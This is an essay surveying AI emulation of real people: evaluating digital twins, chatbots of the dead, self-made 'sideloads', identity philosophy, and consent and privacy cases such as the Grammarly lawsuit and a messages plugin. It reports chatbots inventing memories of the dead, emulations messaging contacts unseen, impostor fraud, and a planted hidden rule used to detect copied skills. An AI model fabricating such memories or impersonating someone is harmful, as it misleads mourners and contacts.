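Automatic judges can miss this kind of fault. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that a reply can get every fact about a character right and still be out of character, and that judges who give one overall score tend to overrate fluent replies. When they had a Qwen model assess goals, attitude to the other person and wording separately, its accuracy by the strictest measure on the hardest test rose from 36.5% to 68.2%.

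### Limits of data, of models and of principle

An emulation can be wrong because its data lack the relevant information, because the model doesn't use information it has, or because the test requires one correct reply when there isn't one. These errors may look the same, but they need different remedies. More records can't correct a model's habits, a better model can't recover an opinion that the person never expressed, and neither can fix the test.

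The twin study shows how to tell the causes of error apart. The regression improved the predictions without any new facts about the person being judged, so part of the error came from the way the model turned impressions into ratings. Adding the twin's answers did not change the accuracy on who liked whom more. Ye and colleagues think that learning a person's taste, and not just how generously they rate, will take more than the one to three past ratings available, so the problem here is a shortage of data. Each person rated each partner only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from people who would have given a different rating the next day.

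Much of what guides a person's behaviour is never recorded. Phan and colleagues drew on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained their own messages and reactions. The users' most common awkward behaviour was judging the assistant's answer by a standard they had never stated. From the messages alone, a reader could tell that a user was dissatisfied but not why. Some judgements don't form until the occasion arises. Ye and colleagues cite speed-dating research in which the largest share of the variation in desire was specific to the pair, and questionnaires filled in beforehand could not predict it. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* concludes that every twin is a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

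Another gap is that people may talk differently to different listeners, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Some REALTALK participants behaved much the same with both partners, while others changed a lot, especially in how quickly they became intimate. In dialogue from television shows, *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding (2025)* found more personal and confrontational words in private talk, and more politeness when others were listening. But in 956 pairs of emails and replies, *Consistent yet Contextual (2026)* found that people who replied kept their own style instead of moving toward the other writer's. A person's style may thus be fairly stable while their openness and manners vary. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications (2026)* makes a similar division, with one set of word habits for the author and another for each regular contact. This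 requires past messages to each contact, and Nadia's forty texts may include none to her manager.

People also change, so old messages can mislead an emulation, and dates in the data don't fully solve the problem. Nor can the data include changes that happen after it was collected. Zhang and Ma found that twins detected cues about time but gave them little weight, and they consider it hard to defend using twins to predict change or judgements tied to a particular moment.

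Even with data about a person, a model sometimes keeps its own conversational habits. In *PRISM-X (2026)*, simulated users had the profiles of real participants and talked to the same models about the same broad subjects, but they drifted to different topics and differed from the real people on all six aspects of conversation measured. *PRISM-X* attributes the drift to the model's own training and safety constraints. Twins can also follow a profile too closely. *Answering the persona, not the person (2026)* reports that twins in the Twin-2K-500 data were more predictable from a few profile facts than the people they represented, which fits the stereotyping that Peng and colleagues found.

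Missing data partly explains the pull toward the default, since a model has to fill gaps with something. But if it were the whole cause, the most capable models would make the best simulated users. On SimulatorArena and the customer-service tasks, a small model trained for the job came closer to real people than more capable models did. Training may therefore reduce faults of this kind, and a more capable assistant won't necessarily have fewer of them.

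People don't always give the same answer twice, so test-retest agreement falls short of 100%. A test that rewards matching one recorded reply therefore favours a twin that is too predictable. A twin that always gave Nadia's most common answer about cities would outscore a perfect emulation that varied as much as she does. In free conversation, so many replies are possible that the chance of an exact match is close to zero.

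Wang and colleagues, whose simulators learned from a judge's guesses about which reply was human, started from this point. They trained one model to match the content of the real reply and another to be indistinguishable from the person. An automatic judge found the two about equally similar to what people had really written, even though only the first was trained to match it. In chats with assistants, human judges preferred the second model's replies to the real ones, while the first model's replies only tied with them. On Reddit, the two models did not differ significantly.

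Inconsistency limits prediction but doesn't rule out emulation. An emulator should aim to reproduce the range of things Nadia might say and how likely each is. Evaluators can't observe that range directly, because she answers a given message once, and her memory of that answer could affect a second one. They have to estimate the range from similar occasions, and data on those is scarce.

A person's inconsistency doesn't excuse every mismatch, either. Nadia might tell a friend to save three months' rent before quitting his job, but after a bad shift she might tell him to just go. An emulation could give either answer and be right about her, even if only one is in the record. It would be wrong if it told him to follow his passion and she would never say that.

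## 2016 to 2026: is an emulation in any sense the person?

Roman Mazurenko died in November 2015, when a car hit him on a Moscow street. His closest friend, Eugenia Kuyda, ran a chatbot startup called Luka, and she had its engineers make a chatbot out of his text messages. *Speak, Memory* (Newton, 2016), an article on the technology site The Verge, described the result. Li and colleagues published the Speaker Model the same year, but they were emulating strangers on Twitter, while the people who wrote to Kuyda's chatbot included Mazurenko's friends and his mother.

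Ten friends and relatives contributed more than 8,000 lines of text, according to an excerpt from Newton's article in The Week, *Her best friend died. So she rebuilt him*. Luka trained a neural network on over 30 million lines of Russian, then trained it further to write like Mazurenko. The chatbot used his own words whenever it could, but they made up only a small percentage of its replies. When Kuyda asked who its best friend was, it answered "Don't show your insecurities," which she thought sounded like him.

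Many of his friends agreed. One of them, Sergey Fayfer, said the phrases were really Mazurenko's, although most of them can't have been. Four others found the project disturbing and refused to talk to the chatbot. Mazurenko's mother told Newton that she hadn't known a lot about her child, and that she was getting to know him by reading what he thought about different subjects. Mazurenko had written some of what she read, but the rest came from a network trained on other people's Russian, and she would have had trouble telling the two apart.

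Kuyda read anonymised logs and concluded that the chatbot's main purpose was to listen. People told it that they missed Mazurenko, and one user sent it long messages about a bad time at work. A chatbot can serve that purpose without being much like him.

While emulations are still easy to fault, people can confuse the questions of whether one is useful, whether it is convincing and whether it is the person. One way to separate these questions is to imagine an emulation that people who knew the target couldn't tell from the real person, and to see which arguments would change.

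### What mourners respond to

Kuyda made her chatbot for one circle of friends, but companies now sell similar ones. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists half a dozen firms, including HereAfter AI, whose chatbot interviews customers about their memories while they are alive, and You, Only Virtual, whose slogan is "Never Have to Say Goodbye". More than half a dozen technology companies in China offer similar services. Startups typically work from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026). In October 2026, Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* described the market as growing.

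Hulick's Science News article *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (2026) describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than perfect accuracy in making chatbots that imitate the dead feel real. The study, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), by Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, had 16 participants aged 22 to 50. Each chose a relative or friend who had died between a few months and more than 20 years earlier.

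Participants first described the dead person's character and way of talking in a short survey. The researchers gave GPT-4 these descriptions and what the participant told them at the start of the session, but no messages written by the dead person. Each participant then chatted with two "ghosts" for about 20 minutes each, in varying order. The "reincarnation" ghost spoke as the dead person, while the "representation" ghost spoke about them in the third person, like a family archivist. A researcher copied every message between the chat and the model and lightly edited the replies, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

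This input is nearly what Li and colleagues had in mind in 2016, a profile of someone the model has never encountered. The judges were acquaintances too, though they knew they were talking to a machine and had no real person to compare it with.

Participants almost always found the first-person ghost more believable, and they mostly noticed the wording. One man's ghost had his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment, because her grandmother had said it, but was put off by Spanish phrases her grandmother hadn't used. Another participant found the replies too long and dry, more like email than texting. Not everyone preferred the first-person ghost. One participant found it "almost too real". Another, whose grandmother used to talk at people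 and not with them, thought the third-person ghost was the better likeness because it happened to talk the same way.

Manning and colleagues describe this as affective accuracy mattering more than factual accuracy. This finding is largely about style and fits the Princeton chats, where a wrong fact did little harm if the style was right. But the study didn't vary how accurate the ghosts were. The ghosts had few facts to get wrong, and participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they would have missed many errors. The results show that vague, warm replies can satisfy a willing mourner for 20 minutes, but not that the mourner would still be satisfied after learning that a particular detail was false.

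Sometimes nobody can check whether what an emulation says about the past is true. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports a study at Fudan University in Shanghai of 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot that played her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this, and asked the researchers whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of effect mnemonic distortion.

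A better emulation would make this problem worse, because the more accurately a chatbot reproduced the grandmother's manner, the easier it would be to believe invented details like the scarf. A better emulation would presumably also be more comforting. Neither effect would show that the grandmother was in any sense there, since the mourner can only judge how well the chatbot matches her own memory of the grandmother.

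### The case that records are enough

A living person can correct an emulation of themselves, and some people are trying to preserve themselves this way. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) defines sideloading as making a digital model of a living person and improving it step by step with that person's feedback. The word comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a father wants to leave behind a model of himself to help his son. Uploading would instead require scanning the brain.

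Turchin made a sideload of himself in about a month, using a very long prompt and no fine-tuning. He sorted what he knew about himself into three levels:

- Core facts have the most power to predict what he will do, such as his age, birthplace and native language. They go in the prompt, where the model takes all of them into account for every reply.
- Long-term memories matter only when something brings them up, such as the name of his literature teacher. They go in a separate store for retrieval.
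- Historical facts are things that happened to him but that he no longer remembers. He uses them only as a source of further facts.

By summer 2024 the core facts took up about 300,000 tokens and the long-term memories, mostly diaries from the previous 15 years, about 800,000. About 30 rules specify how the model should use this material and require it to write out the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as his speech. Turchin then questions the sideload, adding facts when it gets one wrong and a rule or an example when it sounds wrong.

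He estimated that it got 70% of facts right, 20% of what he calls vibe, meaning style and personality, and almost no original ideas. When he asked it for an interesting tweet, the result was usually banal. He also estimated how much of him was in the file. He took 10,000 pages as the amount a person could write down from memory given unlimited time, since Casanova's memoirs run to 3,700 pages and Saint-Simon's to 8,000. His file had about 1,000. These are one man's guesses about himself, but the order (facts, then style, then original ideas) reverses the usual result for adapters, which pick up style first.

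The philosophical support for treating such a model as a kind of survival comes from Derek Parfit. As Iglesias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Parfit argued that what matters when we care about our own future is Relation R, a pattern of connections between the memories, beliefs, desires and personality of someone now and someone later, rather than strict identity. In his example, a machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars from local materials. The person on Mars remembers stepping into the machine. Although those memories have an unusual cause, Parfit thought the traveller had survived in the sense that matters.

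The argument for sideloading is that if psychological connections are what matters, regardless of their cause, then a model with those connections would be enough, even if they came from a text file. And because the connections come in degrees, a partial record could preserve part of what matters.

Turchin and Sitelew advise leaving the identity debate to future philosophers and a future superintelligence, and working on similarity of behaviour. They don't rely on Parfit, but they do compare becoming a sideload to growing up. An adult has lost most childhood memories and thinks differently from the child, yet still counts as a later stage of the same life, so a sideload could be one more stage. They add that a sideload might be more "me" than the original, since Turchin puts in only what is essentially his and leaves out the junk and clichés.

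The comparison with childhood is weak. A child's experiences shaped the adult's habits and reactions directly, including the experiences nobody remembers, while a sideload has only what Turchin thought to write down. The claim about leaving out the junk is also weak, because the person choosing what is essential has the strongest interest in the answer. Voinea and colleagues note that a self-made duplicate reflects how its maker wants to be seen. Lists of distinctive traits also make emulations exaggerate, as the friends in the Personal Imitation Game complained.

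Turchin and Sitelew concede that if anyone could measure "it will be me", sideloading would get one of the lowest scores of all the proposed routes to immortality, ahead of clones only. Their main reason is that what goes on inside a sideload is nothing like what goes on inside a person. Better imitation wouldn't remove this objection, even if friends couldn't tell the sideload from its target.

### What a record of speech leaves out

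Iglesias and colleagues turn that concession into a precise objection. They assume that language models have no subjective experience, and use "Relation D" for the relation that could hold between a person and a duplicate that outwardly has the person's memories, beliefs and personality but feels nothing. Whether Relation D is as good as Relation R depends on whether somebody has to experience the connected memories.

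Even Relation R may not be enough. Jeff McMahan tested it with two cases, which Iglesias and colleagues retell. In the first, a soldier ordered on a mission that means certain death can have an exact living replica made and send it instead. McMahan thinks most people would send the replica, so they don't regard its survival as their own. In the second, a missile is a minute from the Pentagon, and an employee there can transmit the data for a replica to Alaska. Most people would rather leave a replica than nothing. McMahan concludes that full concern for one's own future requires physical continuity of the brain.

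Iglesias and colleagues then suppose that the replicating machine is broken and the only machine left fine-tunes a language model on everything the employee has ever written or said. They aren't sure whether the employee would have any reason, for their own sake, to press the button. They suggest that concern for oneself is strongest where the brain continues, weaker for a conscious replica and weakest for a duplicate without conscious experience, but that each relation comes in degrees. A novelist with Alzheimer's disease might therefore reasonably spend her last lucid months training a duplicate to finish her book, because her future self will have so little in common with her.

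In reply, Lazaridis (2025) accepts that a duplicate might help the novelist, but subtitles the commentary "They Will Matter When Conscious". Another reply, *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025), objects that using a twin for such goals can be self-defeating. If the novelist wanted to have written the book, for example, a book the duplicate wrote won't give her that, however good it is.

None of this depends on how well the duplicate performs. Iglesias and colleagues assume from the start that it would pass a "personalized Turing test", and the objection from experience would apply even to a perfect imitation.

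The objection from memory applies a little differently to an emulation. Nadia once texted that London was fun but that she needed a lie down till Wednesday. If the record contains nothing else about the trip, an emulation asked about it has to invent the rest. A friend who wasn't there can't tell, and no friend can notice the absence of something Nadia never told anyone. An emulation could therefore fool all her friends and still lack much of what she remembers. Only Nadia could find the gaps, which is a good argument for Turchin's method, in which the person corrects the emulation, and a problem for chatbots of the dead, who can't make those corrections.

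Copying causes a separate problem. Suppose a company makes two emulations from Nadia's records, and one talks to her brother Tom while the other talks to her colleagues. If both are Nadia, they are the same person as each other. But a week later only the first has a record of a conversation about Tom's new job, so they can't be the same person. Nadia herself, still alive in Leeds, is a third candidate. Parfit can accept this, because Relation R, unlike identity, can connect one person to several successors. But he then has to give up the idea that any of those successors is her.

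Copies of the same person may differ from the start. Voinea and colleagues point out that a duplicate of your grandfather built from his conversations with you would differ from one built from his conversations with his drinking companions. Wellyanto and colleagues' system likewise had a different character depending on which app its messages came from. A single model built from all of a person's data would be more complete but might be unwelcome. For example, a duplicate of a grandmother might talk to her grandchildren the way she talked to her lovers. *I Contain Multitudes*, another reply to Iglesias and colleagues, proposes making separate duplicates to serve as, for example, a family heirloom, a research archive, a public legacy and a surrogate to finish a project.

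Each duplicate could then be indistinguishable from the person to its own audience but obviously wrong to the others. A test with acquaintances can show only that an emulation matches the person as those acquaintances know them.

### A model playing a part

A third position treats the emulation as a character, which avoids the question of whether it is the person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in a 2026 post that language models are best thought of as actors or authors that can simulate characters. A novelist can write about a frightened man without being frightened, and doesn't become that man by portraying him well.

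In Nadia's case, the actor view distinguishes the model, the character it produces, and Nadia herself. The character can resemble her closely, but the model has no more claim to be her than a novelist has to be his hero. Turchin and Sitelew make nearly the same distinction between the sideload, meaning the personality, and the AI that computes it, which may know far more than the person does. They compare the two to mind and brain, which makes the sideload a candidate for being the person. On the actor view, the sideload is a role the model plays, though the facts about the machine are the same in both accounts.

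The actor view is best at explaining how emulations fail. When Turchin asked his sideload hard questions, it would drop his personality, answer like an assistant and show knowledge he doesn't have. It was also more vulgar and aggressive than he is, probably because of stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. An actor with an incomplete script would fill the gaps in much the same way, by drawing on stock characters.

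If friends couldn't tell the emulation from the person, those failures would be gone, along with the most visible evidence that the emulation is a performance. It could still be one, since a performance can be flawless. But the comparison to a human actor would be harder to defend. An actor has a name and a life to go back to after the show. It isn't obvious what a model would go back to, because on this account its helpful default manner is probably one more character.

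Turchin and Sitelew also observe that people who make these systems tend to say "it's just a program" when an emulation produces distress and "it's almost me" when things go well. They recommend being consistent, whichever view one holds, and using mild test settings, such as a phone call from a friend on an ordinary day. When Turchin told his sideload what it was, it did not take the news easily. Telling it that it had been resurrected worked no better, because the character began to follow science-fiction plots and the event overshadowed its personality.

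### Copies and scarcity

Whether or not a duplicate is in any sense the person, it can do things on their behalf, and that could affect what other people value in the original. *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2024) defines digital duplicates as artificial and at least partial recreations or simulations of real people. People are scarce in the sense that Nadia, for example, can advise only one friend at a time, and she can't spend the same evening with another. A duplicate would let her escape that limit. But many ethicists think scarcity is part of what makes a life, or parts of a life, valuable, so escaping it could take away some of that value.

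Lundgren replied in *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) that if even partial duplicates made the real person less valuable, this would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplication is so easy. He found no support for the argument. Others accepted and extended the framework. Lange applied it to groups, which face limits on maintaining their size, cohesion and function. Miyahara and Shimizu (2025), whose criticism Tech Policy Press summarises, raised the case of rare talents, which lose value once somebody clones them. *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), Nyholm's response to the first critics, described the original interest as being in people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources.

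Much of the disagreement seems to come from those two descriptions. If twenty friends can get Nadia's advice at any hour, each piece of advice is worth less to them because it is less scarce, but the total good she does may go up. Neither change affects her worth as a person. On that reading Lundgren is right, and the loss of scarcity affects what people can charge or be needed for, which could still be serious for someone who makes a living from a rare skill.

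How serious the threat is depends on how good the emulation is. A duplicate with almost no original ideas, like Turchin's, does not threaten a writer whose readers want new ones, but a duplicate that nobody could distinguish from the writer would. This argument therefore gets stronger as emulations improve, unlike the argument from experience.

In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Mann and colleagues separate the practical benefits of a relationship from its intrinsic value. They propose that the intrinsic value requires both partners to experience the relationship, which typically leaves them with shared memories. A duplicate of Nadia could give her friend practical benefits, such as good advice about a job, but not the intrinsic value, because only the friend would be having the experience. If he couldn't tell the duplicate from Nadia, he would still miss out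 on that value, and he would be wrong about something he cares about, because he would believe he had spent the evening with her.

### Living beside a stand-in

The person copied can change too. Turchin had to judge whether each of his sideload's answers was him. He found that this ability tires quickly, and that he risked learning from the chatbot instead of teaching it. He uses the term "chatification" for when someone takes on the speech and thinking of their own sideload. Turchin and Sitelew also cite research suggesting that conversations with chatbots can give people false memories, so using a chatbot to collect someone's memories might alter those memories.

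Nobody has measured chatification in a controlled study, and Turchin describes only his own experience. If it happens, it complicates every test in which the target has spent months building the emulation. Friends would find the two harder to tell apart partly because the person had become more like the emulation, so the emulation would seem to have improved without changing. A perfect copy would not give the person wrong habits, but it would keep showing them who they were when the records ended, and someone who consulted it often might change less than they otherwise would.

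Talking to duplicates of other people may also affect the user. Voinea and colleagues (2025) discuss this using the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's concept of practical identity, the "description under which you value yourself". Being somebody's parent, friend or partner is a large part of that description. Some bereaved parents feel "like a parent and not like a parent simultaneously", and a duplicate might help them keep their values and commitments while they adjust. It might equally stop them adjusting, or let whoever controls it influence how they see themselves. Several of Manning's participants worried about dependence, though more often for a relative than for themselves. A more convincing duplicate would probably strengthen both the good and the bad effects, since both come from users responding to it as they would to the person.

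Suppose Nadia is on night shifts and lets an emulation answer her messages. A friend asks whether to quit his job, and it tells him to save three months' rent first. That may be exactly what she would have said, but she hasn't thought about his situation, doesn't know he asked, and won't wonder next week how he is getting on. He has received a prediction of her judgement, which differs from her judgement even if the words are identical. If he follows the advice and it goes badly, it isn't clear that he can fairly be angry with her, unless she agreed to take responsibility for whatever the emulation sent.

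Danaher and Nyholm make transparency one of their conditions for acceptable duplicates, according to Tech Policy Press, but Manning's study suggests that telling him he is talking to a duplicate would be only a partial remedy. All the participants knew they were talking to a simulation, and the third-person ghost introduced itself as speaking about the dead person. Several of them still called it "grandma" or "grandpa" straight away. One explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" A further question, which the law has begun to address, is whether Nadia's friends and family agreed to have their messages used in this way.

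The person and the emulation also build up separate histories over time. Turchin's sideload treats 9 March 2024 as the current date and has no information about anything later. A friend could expose it by asking about last week, as the best judges in the Princeton study did, so an emulation that passes when it is made will need constant updating to keep passing. If Nadia updates hers from her own life, it stays close to her but lacks the experiences behind the updates. If it learns from its own conversations, it becomes less like her, and her friends come to share jokes, quarrels and promises with it that she has never heard of.

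Turchin and Sitelew recommend archiving every conversation so that a later version of the sideload can absorb it, and she could read the transcripts too. But reading that she promised to be at Tom's for Christmas would not make her remember promising, and she would have to decide whether to go.

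## 2023 to 2026: consent, other people's messages and the law

Nadia could supply the profile and forty texts that an emulation of her needs, but so could her brother Tom, who has them on his phone, and probably a former partner. Progress toward the 2016 goal reduces the data an emulation needs, so more people could make one without asking her.

Others besides Nadia would have reason to object. Her archive is full of other people's messages, her friends might mistake the emulation for her, and her family would have to live with it after her death.

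### The person imitated

Some people clearly agree to be emulated. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications, and used it to help with drafts. He was so impressed by the results that he opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" (a package of instructions that an AI agent can load) to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out an idea on it before bringing it to him.

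Allaire chose the material, judged the results and decided to share them. He could correct a draft before anyone else read it, but he can't check every answer the skill gives an employee, who may act on it. If the internal communications include remarks he meant for two or three colleagues, the skill might also repeat them to anyone at the company. His consent to using the skill for drafts did not cover its use by employees, so he had to decide again.

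Employees have much less control than a chief executive. Caixin (2026) reports that Li Yao, a video editor, found after resigning that her former company was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements without her consent. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) describes a gaming and media company in Shandong that trained an avatar on a former employee's chat logs, documents and decision-making habits so that it could do his job. The Jerusalem Post reports that a current employee called the avatar "a bit clumsy" and said the man had consented, though consent means less when an employer asks for it.

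It is also unclear what an employer has the right to copy. Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer quoted in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026), says that design drawings belong to the company, but that collecting someone's work records and emails without consent is an abuse of personal information. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become ‘skills’*, point out that it is hard to separate the judgement a worker learned on the job from the judgement they brought to it. They add that former employees often can neither refuse such copying nor share in the profits.

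The best-documented case of imitation in text without consent involves the writing assistant Grammarly. In August 2025 it launched Expert Review, which offered paying customers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the investigative journalist Julia Angwin alleges that the company never asked her or hundreds of others for permission, and that she learned about it from another journalist's article. The feature displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside remarks such as "Sharpen the opening".

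Angwin objects that customers received advice she never gave and might disagree with, and that someone who got a bad grade after following it could blame her. Grammarly has withdrawn the feature, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. A forum post, *A writer is suing Grammarly*, reproduces a statement to The Atlantic in which the chief executive of Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, called the claims "without merit".

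Expert Review was a weak emulation, since any editor might say "Sharpen the opening". The harm that Angwin describes came from attaching her name to the advice, and it would have been much the same even if the advice had not resembled hers at all. A closer imitation would have made the false attribution easier to believe, and it could have competed with her for work even without her name on it.

### The people on the other side of the conversation

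The author imitated in the Personal Imitation Game had sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. Another 2,949 people, including friends, colleagues and romantic partners, had written the remaining 265,000 or so. They had not explicitly consented, and some had since died.

An ethics board supervised the study by Wellyanto and colleagues. Only the lead author saw the raw messages, which never left his own device. He filtered out sensitive conversations, replaced names with codes and deleted the key. A facilitator watched every game, ready to stop it if the system mentioned a friend by name, but it never did. The team destroyed the processed messages at the end of the study. They note that removing names can limit what such a system remembers, so protecting Tom this way could make an emulation of Nadia worse at talking about him.

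Few people who experiment on their own messages will have an ethics board. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, summarise conversations, and draft and send replies. The plugin opens the kind of archive an emulator needs, though it isn't an emulator itself. Sataua (2026) explains in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the user has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not have to.

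OpenAI says the plugin is off until the user installs it, reads messages only when a request calls for them, and doesn't upload or index the whole archive. ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user chooses to save one in the cloud, any messages quoted in it go there too.

The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware, because his contacts would never know that he had let a third party read their messages. Dave Richardson, of the security company Lookout, thought the word was "a little too strong", since spyware works without its user's permission, but he agreed that the risk was significant. Apple's end-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but it can't stop the recipient from showing it to someone else. Proton, which sells privacy products and so has an interest in the dispute, also warned about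 the effect on people who never use ChatGPT.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation raised many of these concerns in its newsletter, but it also gave a good reason not to treat the problem as new. Anyone can screenshot a message, even one sent on the encrypted app Signal, and store it with any company. Martin Shelton, the foundation's digital security deputy, therefore called this a problem of human trust more than of technology.

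### Contextual integrity

Wellyanto and colleagues analyse both their archive and the plugin using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this theory, each social setting has norms about how information should travel, and a flow that violates them is a breach of privacy. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it travels.

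Suppose Tom texts Nadia that he is about to lose his job and hasn't told their parents.

| | Tom texts Nadia | Nadia has an online assistant summarise their chat | Nadia's emulation tells a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| About | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Tom | Nadia | The emulation |
| Recipient | Nadia | The company running the assistant | The colleague |
| Information | His job trouble | His job trouble and everything else in the chat | His job trouble |
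| Terms | In confidence | The company's rules on storage and legal access | None |

The last column is an obvious breach, and would be one even if Nadia had told the colleague herself. The middle column is harder to judge. Tom would probably not mind if Nadia asked a close friend how to help him, and an assistant that ran entirely on her own computer would not add a recipient. With the plugin, the messages stay on her Mac by default, but OpenAI still processes whatever she asks ChatGPT about, as Shelton notes.

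The plugin can also produce information that no single message contained. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that it will summarise whom a user talks to and what about. By sending Nadia his texts, Tom didn't agree to a report showing that he only writes when he needs money. Confidentiality rules are much stricter in some relationships. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* raises the case of a client who texts a lawyer, where confidentiality is a professional duty.

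This also answers part of the argument about screenshots. A screenshot of Tom's confession would breach the same norm, so the fact that people could always take screenshots doesn't excuse the plugin. The plugin does reduce the effort, since one request can cover years of conversation with dozens of people. The theory is less helpful about practices too new to have norms. If most people come to expect that their friends' assistants read everything, the same flow of information could stop being a breach even if nobody agreed to it.

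Wellyanto and colleagues think messaging platforms should enforce consent, because a platform could notify the other person, respect a refusal for that conversation and withdraw access later. Apple can't easily do this for the plugin, which reads a local copy of the archive. Nobody can ask permission from people who have died or changed their numbers since 2014. An emulator could reduce the problem by learning only from what the target wrote. Luan and colleagues came close to this in 2017 by training on their targets' standalone posts. But a reply without the message it answered is much weaker evidence of how somebody talks to people.

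A chat log can also be used to imitate the other person in it. Ex-skill, one of dozens of Chinese spin-offs of a tool called COLLEAGUE.SKILL, uses WeChat history to imitate how a former partner wrote, including their cold one-word replies, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't*. Nadia's chat with a former partner could be used to imitate either of them.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original tool, which has its own setting for private relationships. The paper lists "non-consensual simulation" and misuse of private chats among the risks of that setting, and recommends keeping such skills on the user's own device. It also recommends that publication in the project's gallery be opt-in, with a statement from whoever submits the skill, but the person opting in is the one who made the skill, not the person it imitates. Users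 also correct a skill by telling it, for example, "he would not say that", so an imitation of a former partner will drift toward the user's opinion of them. Zhou and colleagues call for explicit participation but leave questions of consent to a separate review.

### People who don't know what they are talking to

People who are told they would be talking to an emulation can at least decline, and some do. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double. He told The Straits Times that this "didn't go very well" because the students wanted to meet him.

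Concealment takes that choice away and is becoming easy. According to Proton, users of the Messages plugin normally approve each message before it is sent, but they can give standing permission for a conversation. ChatGPT could then write to Tom from Nadia's account without her ever reading the message.

Impostors could use the same techniques for fraud or identity theft. Wellyanto and colleagues needed no model training or special hardware for their system, so they think a motivated individual could build something similar. Their target supplied his own personality test and autobiography, which an impostor would not have. But an impostor's victims would be less wary than the Game's judges.

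### What a packaged person gives away

COLLEAGUE.SKILL turns somebody's chat logs, emails and documents into a few text files, including one on how the person works and another on how they communicate. Anyone who has the files can load them into their own agent. When Zhou and colleagues checked on 28 May 2026, the tool's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, measured how much such files reveal. They used 50 simulated users, each with a profile covering demographics, background, personality and communication style. For each user, a language model wrote 50 questions the user might ask an AI assistant and expanded them into three-round conversations. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash then turned each user's conversations into skills by three methods, one adapted from COLLEAGUE.SKILL.

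The study had one measure of leakage from the files and two of what an agent does with them:

- Coverage is the share of the user's attributes that a judge model could find in the skill.
- Question accuracy is the share of direct questions about the user that an agent with the skill got right.
- Vocabulary gain measures imitation. If r is the rate at which the user's typical expressions turn up in generated text, then

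gain = (r(skill) − r(nothing)) / (r(full profile) − r(nothing)).

A gain of 0% means the agent did no better than one without personal information, and 100% means it did as well as one with the user's full profile.

Overall coverage was 55% to 66% for every combination of model and method. With GPT-5.4 and the most revealing method, the skills contained 92% of the attributes describing how users communicated but only 19% of the demographic ones. Leaving out Nadia's age and address would therefore do little to stop a skill from writing like her.

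Xiang and colleagues then tried to protect the users by changing the conversations before anyone made a skill from them. One defence rewrote each message in a neutral style before the user sent it. The other added a follow-up message that stated false personal details as facts to each finished conversation. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 with the same method.

| | Coverage | Question accuracy | Vocabulary gain |
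|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| Messages rewritten in a neutral style | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| False details added afterwards | 59.0% | 53.4% | 35.1% |

Rewriting removed most of the imitation of style, but coverage of personality attributes fell only from 69.0% to 66.3%. What people ask about evidently reveals a good deal about them, however they phrase it. The defence also has a serious drawback, because Nadia would have to stop writing like herself to use it with her friends.

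A third defence tried to make copying detectable by planting a hidden rule in the conversations, for instance that the user adds a small mood tag in brackets when asking the assistant to check a fact. If a skill later showed the same habit, that would be evidence that it came from those conversations. When the researchers planted the rule during the conversations, it appeared in 98% of the skills made by the most revealing method and 40% of those made by the method from COLLEAGUE.SKILL. Agents running on the COLLEAGUE.SKILL versions never acted on the rule, probably because that method had turned the habit into a general character trait.

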